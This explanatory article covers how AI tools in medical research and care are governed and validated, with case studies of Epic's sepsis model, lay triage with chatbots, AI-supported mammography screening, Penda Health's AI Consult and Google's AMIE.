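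The guideline permits extensive use of software. It expects computerised systems to be fit for their purpose, and it allows researchers to use technology to inform participants and obtain their consent. But it requires qualified individuals to design and conduct trials. The middle column of the table below gives examples of work that an AI system could prepare, and the right-hand column lists the people to whom the guideline assigns the decision or the responsibility.

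| Part of the trial | What AI could prepare | Who decides or answers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Draft protocol, calculation of patient numbers | The sponsor and investigator |
| Ethical approval | Draft application, check for missing documents | An independent committee, whose participating members vote |
| Consent | Plain-language information, answers to common questions | The participant, or a legal representative |
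| Medical care | Suggested doses, warnings about test results | A qualified physician or other qualified health professional |
| Safety | Sorting reports, looking for patterns | The investigator and sponsor, with continuing committee review |
| Results | Analysis code, tables, a draft report | The sponsor and investigator |

The sponsor is the company or institution that takes responsibility for starting and managing the trial, and the investigator leads it at a hospital or clinic. Both can delegate tasks, but "they retain overall responsibility for their respective activities". If an AI system miscalculates a dose, the investigator therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

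**Consent** requires a voluntary decision by someone who understands the risks, burdens and possible benefits. An AI system might spend more time explaining these than a hurried doctor would, and do so in the patient's own language. It cannot consent on the patient's behalf, however accurately it might predict the answer, because the patient has a right to make the decision. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, holds physicians and other researchers responsible for protecting participants even after they consent, and its 2024 revision kept this rule.

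An ethics committee has to approve a trial before the first participant joins. The guideline recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest lies outside medical science and one who is independent of the institution. They examine the protocol, the consent materials, any payments to participants and the investigator's qualifications. A committee may invite outside experts, which suggests that AI could act as an adviser, but only members who take part in the discussion should vote.

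*Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* warns that AI may omit critical details from an ethics application, such as the psychological risks of a study involving trauma survivors. It also notes that AI lacks legal and moral capacity. The first objection may weaken as systems improve, and people omit details too. But the lack of capacity is a reason to have people vote on applications even if AI becomes better than they are at finding errors.

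A qualified physician, dentist or other qualified health professional must have overall responsibility for medical care in a trial. Other appropriately qualified professionals can deliver the care and make day-to-day decisions. According to *Summary of Key Changes in the ICH E6 (R3) Guidelines*, the latest version of the guidelines confirms that health professionals other than doctors and dentists can hold this overall responsibility. Regulators have therefore changed who may be responsible for participants' care, and could change it again.

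**Safety monitoring** is perhaps where software has the clearest advantage, because it can watch incoming data around the clock. But frequent checks raise the risk of a false positive. If researchers test the accumulating results five times, accepting a 5% risk each time, the overall risk rises to about 14%. Trials therefore often set stopping rules in advance, with a threshold stricter than 5% for each test.

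An AI system could apply such a rule exactly, but someone has to write it and decide what to do about a harm that the rule does not cover. The guideline allows a trial to continue only if its expected benefits justify its risks, and an ethics committee can suspend or end its approval of the trial. If a doubled dose prevents some strokes but causes dangerous potassium levels in some patients, researchers can use the data to estimate how many of each to expect, but not to determine how many prevented strokes would justify one case of dangerous potassium levels.

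Drug companies also use AI to produce evidence for regulators, for example by predicting which patients will have a serious reaction. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed judging such a model by how much a decision depends on its output and how much harm a wrong decision would do. A model that prompts an extra blood test would therefore need less evidence than one that replaces the test. Riskier uses would require more evidence, but an autonomous system could in principle meet that requirement.

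### Who answers for the finished paper?

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises journals not to list chatbots as authors, because chatbots cannot take responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the work. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP paper lists Claude as its only author, but readers who doubt its proof can run the checker again. They can't rerun a clinical trial, so when they doubt a clinical paper, they depend much more on someone who knows how the researchers collected the data and can explain what went wrong.

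Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, warn of a responsibility gap in science. The software cannot be accountable, and researchers may not be fully responsible if they had too little training, did not know the system's limits or could not understand its output. In that case nobody is fully responsible for an error, even when a false finding influences drug approvals or medical practice.

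Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor", who would oversee AI-assisted work and answer for its integrity. A journal or hospital would then at least know whom to ask. But the guarantor needs enough time and skill to check the work, and Hosseini and colleagues worry that AI will erode that skill. If software takes over the routine tasks that junior researchers learn from, fewer people will later be able to tell whether the software has done those tasks properly.

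Time for checking AI output is already short. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) argue in *Research with AI Agents* that only people who can check a result can bear responsibility for it, and that people can check AI output "only to a very limited extent". An AI search may return 10 to 50 references in ten minutes, but someone still has to read them. Current models with web search seldom invent references, but in a quarter to a half of their citations, the source does not support the specific claim. Checking that the paper exists does not reveal this error. Agents' records of their own steps are usually too long to read, and the explanations agents give do not reliably describe how they reached an answer.

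Lotz and Wenzel used AI agents to find literature for their article, then read every cited work themselves and caught one-sided assessments and wrong author names. Checking every source is practical for a short article, but for the Cochrane updates it would mean going back through 146,276 records, which would remove most of the benefit of using the software.

### Can software do the checking?

Automated checks, which programmers already use, can catch code that does not run, but code that runs perfectly may still measure something of no medical importance. Lotz and Wenzel describe such checks in SPARK, a system from Cologne that proposes features of tumour tissue to measure and writes the code to measure them. SPARK tests each piece of code on ten small sections of a tissue image. If the code fails, a second AI agent receives the error message and can revise the code up to three times.

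When a task stays the same, researchers can test the tool once instead of checking every result. Hospitals validate laboratory analysers against reference samples, then rely on them without repeating each blood test by hand. Screening studies for a review is a fairly similar task. But an agent that receives a different research question each time does not fit this approach, because good performance on old questions may not carry over to the new one. Lotz and Wenzel suggest validating the agent's individual tools, such as an image analyser or a database search, but the agent's choice of which tool to use would remain untested.

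Auditing a random sample of the output works poorly when the errors that matter are rare. Suppose otto-SR had wrongly rejected ten eligible studies among the roughly 146,000 records in the Cochrane updates. If an auditor rereads a random fraction f of the rejected records, the chance of missing all ten is about (1 − f)¹⁰. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to reread about 26% of the rejected records, or some 38,000. It would be more efficient to concentrate on borderline cases and on studies that the included papers cite.

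A second screener could reduce the number of missed studies, provided that a study goes forward whenever either screener accepts it. In the otto-SR test, the software missed 3.3% of eligible studies and human screeners missed 18.3%. If screeners' errors are independent, the software and a person together would miss about 0.6%, while two AI systems that each missed 3.3% would together miss only about 0.1%. That assumption is harder to defend for two AI systems, since models trained on similar text may miss the same unusually worded study. A human screener may therefore be worth having despite a higher error rate, because people tend to make different mistakes from AI systems.

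Automated checking can replace much of the human work when the question is fixed and the answer is already in the literature, but new medical claims need new evidence. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis (scarring). Peltz chose two candidates, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted cell regeneration.

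Rereading existing research could not have established this in advance. Google DeepMind acknowledges that AI has made ideas easier to produce much faster than it has made them easier to test, and even an automated laboratory has to wait for cells to grow. To find out whether either drug helps people with liver fibrosis, researchers would need patients willing to take it and a physician willing to take responsibility for their care.

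## What must be shown before an AI output counts as clinically valid?

Medical software, like a new drug, needs testing on the people it is meant for. Analytical validity means the software computes correctly, clinical validity means its output matches the patient's real condition, and clinical utility means patients do better because of it. Each builds on the one before and needs its own evidence.

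### From a correct score to a healthier patient

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals use software that reads each patient's record every few minutes and calculates a sepsis score. Engineers can test the software's analytical validity without patients by confirming that it calculates the score correctly and always produces the same score from the same record.

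Software can calculate a sepsis score perfectly from a formula that has little to do with sepsis, so researchers have to compare the scores with what happened to real patients to establish clinical validity. A valid score may still not help anyone if the alert it triggers arrives after a doctor has started antibiotics, or if nurses have stopped reading alerts because most are false. To establish utility, researchers have to compare patients treated with and without the software, ideally in a randomised trial.

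Researchers describe clinical validity with a few measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, so a nurse who receives a sepsis alert would use this measure, rather than sensitivity or specificity, to judge how likely the patient is to have sepsis. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition.

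The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the software ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures whether the predicted risks match how often the condition occurs. If the software is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk have the condition. Software that reported double each patient's true risk would still rank patients correctly, but it would show a 10% risk as 20% and mislead a doctor weighing that risk against a drug's side effects.

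### How many sepsis alerts were right?

Epic Systems, a US electronic health records company, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the hospital's alert threshold, sensitivity was 33% and specificity was 83%.

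In 1,000 such stays, 70 patients have sepsis and 930 do not. The model flags 33% of the 70, which is 23 patients, and misses the other 47. It also wrongly flags 17% of the 930, which is 158 patients. Only 23 of the 181 flagged patients have sepsis, or about 13%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

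The study reported 12%. The small difference comes from rounding, because the exact prevalence was 6.6%. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the result depends heavily on how common sepsis is:

| Share of stays with sepsis | Correct alerts per 1,000 stays | False alerts per 1,000 stays | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 4% |
| 7% | 23 | 158 | 13% |
| 20% | 66 | 136 | 33% |

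An intensive care unit and a general ward could therefore get very different value from the same software. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would probably differ too, because the patients differ in more than their rate of sepsis.

These figures are now history. Epic released a second version in November 2022, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. For each system they chose the alert threshold that gave 60% sensitivity:

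| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Specificity | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site. At Michigan it caught 60% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% in the 2021 study, with the same specificity. Yet the share of alerts that were correct rose only from 12% to 13%, because sepsis was rarer among the patients in the newer study, which included people seen only in the emergency department. At the earlier prevalence of 7%, that share would have been about 21%. MetroHealth had the best AUC of the four sites, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times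 as common.

The new model typically gave its correct warnings 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, which could be long enough to matter. But staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The study did not examine whether fewer patients died, so it did not show whether the model was useful. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the new version, and more than 100 still used the old one.

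Software that is already in use can also affect the data used to test it. Researchers counted a patient as having suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which then count as evidence that the alert was right. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

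### When the hospital changes

Independent tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that had read only the study with the highest AUC would have had no reason to expect that the model could perform so poorly elsewhere.

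Some of the variation comes from the patients. The second version did better at health systems where more of the sepsis began before admission, and such cases are generally easier to predict. Some also comes from how hospitals work. The model needs a complete blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour after a patient arrives. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, so the study left them out. At Emory the figure was 10%. A slow laboratory can therefore make good software less useful.

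The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Training the model locally helps adapt it, but each hospital then has a slightly different model, so one hospital's results are weaker evidence for another.

### When the software predicts the wrong thing

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as closer follow-up, to patients with complex needs, and use software to choose who gets it. One widely used algorithm ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. Cost is a convenient stand-in for need. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that it is "available in many data sets" and needs no cleaning (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*).

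*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Two people might have equally severe diabetes and heart disease, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. An algorithm that ranks patients by predicted cost will place the first person higher even if it predicts both costs exactly, although the second may need more help. Among patients receiving extra help, removing the bias would raise the share who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

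The algorithm did what its designers intended. It predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients, according to slides on the study in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*. Testing it at another hospital would not have exposed the problem if the testers had also measured success by cost. Finding the problem required comparing the scores with signs of illness, such as poorly controlled chronic conditions.

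The first Epic model had a similar weakness. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but they considered its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Part of the gap between Epic's figures and theirs therefore came from a disagreement about what the model should predict.

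### When ordinary people use it

Language models such as ChatGPT do well on medical exams and written cases. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether this ability helps members of the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

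The Oxford team randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search. Given the full scenarios, the models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and worse at naming a condition.

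The correct answer got lost in two places:

| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 91 to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model mentions it while talking to a participant | 66 to 73% |
| Participant includes it in the final answer | under 34.5% |

First, people left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, people often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct.

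Exam questions and simulated patients did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. When the team had AI systems play the patients, the simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their success at identifying the conditions in a scenario was unrelated to the participants' success.

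The study is limited because its participants were not ill. Ethan Goh of Stanford University, quoted in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, noted that people may ask about invented symptoms differently from their own. The conversations also took place between August and October 2024, and OpenAI told reporters, citing internal data, that its current models were significantly better.

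### Have newer systems narrowed the gap?

The best evidence that they can comes from changing how the software talks to people. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to describe their own symptoms to one of five AI agents. One agent let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. All four did better than the user-led agent, and they included the right diagnosis in their top five suggestions in roughly 72 to 78% of cases.

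All five agents used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already old when the study appeared, so the interviewing agents' advantage did not come from a more knowledgeable model. They addressed the first of the two losses in the Oxford study by asking people for information they had left out. The agents' lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors could not ask their own questions.

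The second loss remains untested. Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list but did not measure what users believed or did after reading it. Their standard for a correct diagnosis was also imperfect, because it relied on the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a health care provider.

Tests of 2026 models without human users give mixed results. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. Researchers gave it 60 written cases in 16 variants each, and it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this percentage came from only four of the 60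 cases, repeated with variations. They also ran the 60 cases in their basic form on six other models from early 2026, which gave acceptable answers about 82% of the time, compared with 80% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions.

The answer format could matter as much as the model. In one asthma emergency, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers, but in none of the 25 where it had to reply with a letter from A to D. Across the 60 cases, however, free text scored slightly lower than the original format. On the four emergencies, every free-text answer that counted as not urgent enough still told the patient to get care the same day.

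Newer systems therefore seem better at collecting information and do fairly well on written cases, but none of these studies shows that people make better decisions with them. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial that finished in July 2025, comes closer to the Oxford design. It compared AI-assisted searching with an ordinary internet search among 6,360 people. Its results would test newer models more directly than another set of written cases.

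User satisfaction is a poor substitute for such a trial. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found clear differences in quality. Ten laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. The groups were small, but patients can't report poor answers they don't recognise.

### Why language models are harder to validate

A sepsis model receives a known set of measurements, and researchers can describe the patients on whom it works. A language model accepts anything a person can type, so nobody can test every kind of input. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* describes an audit of five chatbots in which experts rated 32% of answers to open-ended questions as highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones. The researchers wrote leading questions and used free models from February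 2025, so the rates probably overstate the current risk. But patients mostly ask open-ended questions, so a validation based on closed ones would miss much of the problem.

Small differences in wording can also change a model's advice. In the Oxford study, two participants sent a model very similar descriptions of symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

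A model's answers also vary when the wording of the question is identical. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one out of ten replies to a particular question. A tester who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous advice, the tester must ask 29 times, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The tester must then do the same for every other question. Making the answers more consistent reduces this work but does not make the advice correct. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) found that a model still underestimated the urgency of serious symptoms under settings that made its answers more repeatable.

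Researchers may not be testing the product that patients use. They usually send questions through a programming interface, which lets them run thousands automatically, while patients use an app with the company's own added instructions and features. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 patients' questions to the same OpenAI models by both routes, three times each. With GPT-5.3, the app asked the user for more information in 76% of replies and the programming interface in 54%. With GPT-5.4 the pattern reversed, with 52% for the app and 77% for the programming interface. Asking users questions improved accuracy in the Fitbit study, so this difference could affect whether the advice is right.

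The medical content differed much less. The diagnoses, tests and referrals in two replies overlapped by about 61% when the replies came from different routes and 65% when they came from the same route. Testing through the programming interface is therefore still informative, but Pu and colleagues used no chat history or connected medical records, and patients' apps may draw on both.

A validation can also go out of date quickly. Pu and colleagues collected their main data in April 2026, but when they returned in August to test ChatGPT Health, the app no longer offered GPT-5.4. A company can also change a model's hidden instructions without changing its name, and outside researchers may have no way of knowing. *Artificial Intelligence Tools in Pre-Travel Health Consultations* describes a test of 22 versions of ChatGPT in which advice on when to seek care varied more in newer versions. The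 advice was about 70% accurate on average and often recommended more care than was needed.

OpenAI's reply to the Oxford study is reasonable, because a poor result for GPT-4o does not prove that its successors are poor. By the same reasoning, a good result for one version does not validate the next. A hospital can reduce the problem by staying on one version and, before accepting an update, repeating its tests with cases the developer has never seen, but members of the public using an app can't do this. The FDA's proposal to assess the competency of generative software is one response to this problem.

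### What the reporting standards require

Reporting standards tell researchers what to disclose so that readers can judge a study. The main ones for medical AI apply to different stages of testing:

| Standard | Type of study | Examples of what researchers must report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Developing or testing a prediction model | Where the data came from, who the patients were, how the researchers defined the outcome, and how well the model performed |
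| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use with real patients | How clinicians used the system, what errors occurred, and how it changed their work |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | Which version ran, how it received its data, what users did with its output, and how it failed |

These requirements would have exposed several of the problems above. They let readers ask whether billing codes or costs are the right thing for a model to predict, and whether the version described is still in use. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) also cites two newer guidelines for language models, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART. CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice.

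None of the standards sets a pass mark. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI in their 2026 study and reported that 74% to 87% of the new sepsis model's alerts were false. Following TRIPOD+AI therefore means only that readers can examine the evidence.

### Did accepted medicine ever meet this standard?

Doctors have long used treatments and rules of thumb that nobody had tested thoroughly, so it may seem unfair to demand more of software. The sepsis research gives this objection some support. Wong and colleagues note that the second version of Epic's model outperforms several simple scoring rules that hospitals commonly use to identify sepsis. If a hospital rejected the model because most of its alerts were false and went back to one of those rules, its patients could be worse off. Similarly, people in the Oxford control group, who had no help from AI, usually chose the wrong response.

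The objection is right that software should be compared with the care it would replace. It should have to match or improve on that care for the same patients, but it need not be perfect. Still, past failures to test treatments are a weak reason to skip testing software. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, on the reasonable assumption that this would prevent deaths. When researchers ran a large randomised trial, patients who took two of the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, so they would have passed a test of that effect alone.

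Software can also spread a mistake faster than an individual doctor can. The second Epic model was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, and a flaw in its design could affect all of them at once. This scale makes testing more important. It also makes testing cheaper per patient, because hundreds of hospitals can use the results of one good study, even if each still needs a local check.

How much proof an AI output needs depends on how it will be used. At Michigan, about one in eight of the new model's alerts was correct. If an alert only prompts a nurse to look at the patient, eight quick checks to find one case of sepsis may be a good use of time. If the software ordered antibiotics by itself, about seven of every eight patients it treated would not have sepsis, so the hospital would need far better predictions before it could remove the nurse's check.

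## What have trials with patients shown?

The sepsis studies tested predictions but did not establish whether patients did better. Trials in which AI influences patients' care can show whether it reduces errors, saves staff work or improves health. Only improved health counts as clinical utility, and most trials so far have measured errors and workload more convincingly than health.

### One radiologist instead of two

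In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

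Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily improve health, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening (or within two years of the last screening). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

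MASAI, a non-inferiority trial, tested whether AI-supported screening was worse than standard screening by more than a margin chosen in advance, which was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial passed because the upper limit was just below the margin of 1.20. It did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. A 20% rise would have meant about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. Statistics can rule out a rise of that size, but people have to judge whether a smaller one would be acceptable in exchange for 44% less reading.

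Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones, so the difference needs careful interpretation. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The remaining 1.2 probably include cancers that the next screening would have found, and may include some that would never have needed treatment.

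The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 versus 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 versus 48). This is encouraging, but small invasive cancers can be harmless too. Results from later screening rounds and, eventually, data on deaths from breast cancer would be stronger evidence.

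At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports removing the second reader but provides much less evidence about removing both. According to AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers told reporters that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 1.7 of Transpara, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had found. If a clinic had left every lower-scoring mammogram unread, it would have missed the other 13%. Version 2.1 raised the share to 93.5%, but was no better at giving the top score to mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer.

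A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 came closer to autonomy because its AI strategy classed low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms under this strategy. The strategy found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests.

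Two radiologists also read all 31,301 women's mammograms in the usual way, so the women were not relying on the software alone. Under the strategy, every mammogram the software cleared counted as normal, so all the cancers found this way were in the third that people read. The extra detection therefore came from radiologists working with AI.

### A second opinion on every visit

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and usually work without a doctor present. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at each stage of a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal but may then ignore it.

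*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics after Penda randomly gave the AI tool to about half of its clinicians. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of the records. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

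The reviewers saw only written records, and the tool encourages fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without it. Pairs of reviewers agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which was another reason to want an independent trial.

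*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the results of that trial, which ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

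| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First study: patients not feeling better after eight days | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| First study: median time with the clinician | 16.4 minutes | 13.0 minutes |
| Randomised trial: treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Randomised trial: hospitalisation or death | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Randomised trial: median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

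None of the differences in health was statistically significant. The tool did not save clinicians time in either study, and in the first it lengthened visits by more than three minutes. It may have saved money, since antibiotics in the trial cost about 15 US cents less per patient with AI after statistical adjustment, and running the model cost 4 cents.

On the main outcome, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI cut the odds of failure by 23%. The confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Adjustment matters because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. Still, the estimate is weak evidence of a benefit because it changed direction after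 adjustment.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect the effect it was likely to find. It enrolled enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from an on-screen warning. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per arm, by the sample-size formula used earlier for the blood-pressure trial. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, and the planners' allowance for this would raise the figure to about 16,000.

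Fewer errors may make so little difference to health because most errors that reviewers find evidently do no visible harm within two weeks. Judging by the first study's figures, reviewers saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Sometimes the illness passes anyway, and sometimes the error is something like incomplete advice to the patient. Other errors, such as a missed diagnosis of high blood pressure, would take years to cause visible harm.

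Patients' own reports can also mislead. In the first study, Korom and colleagues found that patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% vs. 12.3%). Many patients may have wanted the antibiotic they did not need.

An average can also hide large benefits to a few patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinical officer heard an abnormal sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credits AI Consult and says that without it, "That child would have just gone home." The average could also hide rare harms. The trial recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers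 decided not to extend the trial.

### Chatbots that see the patient first

Unlike AI Consult, Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) talks directly to patients. It interviews them by text, asks follow-up questions and suggests possible diagnoses. After several studies with actors, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient used AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the clinician received the transcript.

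A physician watched every conversation live over a video call. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, the AI caused the patient serious distress, the conversation might lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. The researchers enrolled ten patients first, then paused recruitment to review all the data.

Supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations. They spoke to the patient three times, twice to clarify symptoms or explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as a future one. This is reassuring, but 100 conversations are too few to show that harm would be rare. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations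 without a stop.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases analysed, and its first choice matched in 55. The final diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE, because in 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis and the clinicians who made it could have read AMIE's list beforehand. Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians' overall, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cheaper. No patient or clinician saw AMIE's treatment plans.

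The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE reduced errors, saved work or improved health. Having a physician watch every chat added work. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental health problems, and people who could connect only by phone. Two patients whose visits the clinic had recorded under other reasons turned out, once in the chat, to want to discuss a pregnancy or their mental health. An autonomous system would have to notice such cases by itself.

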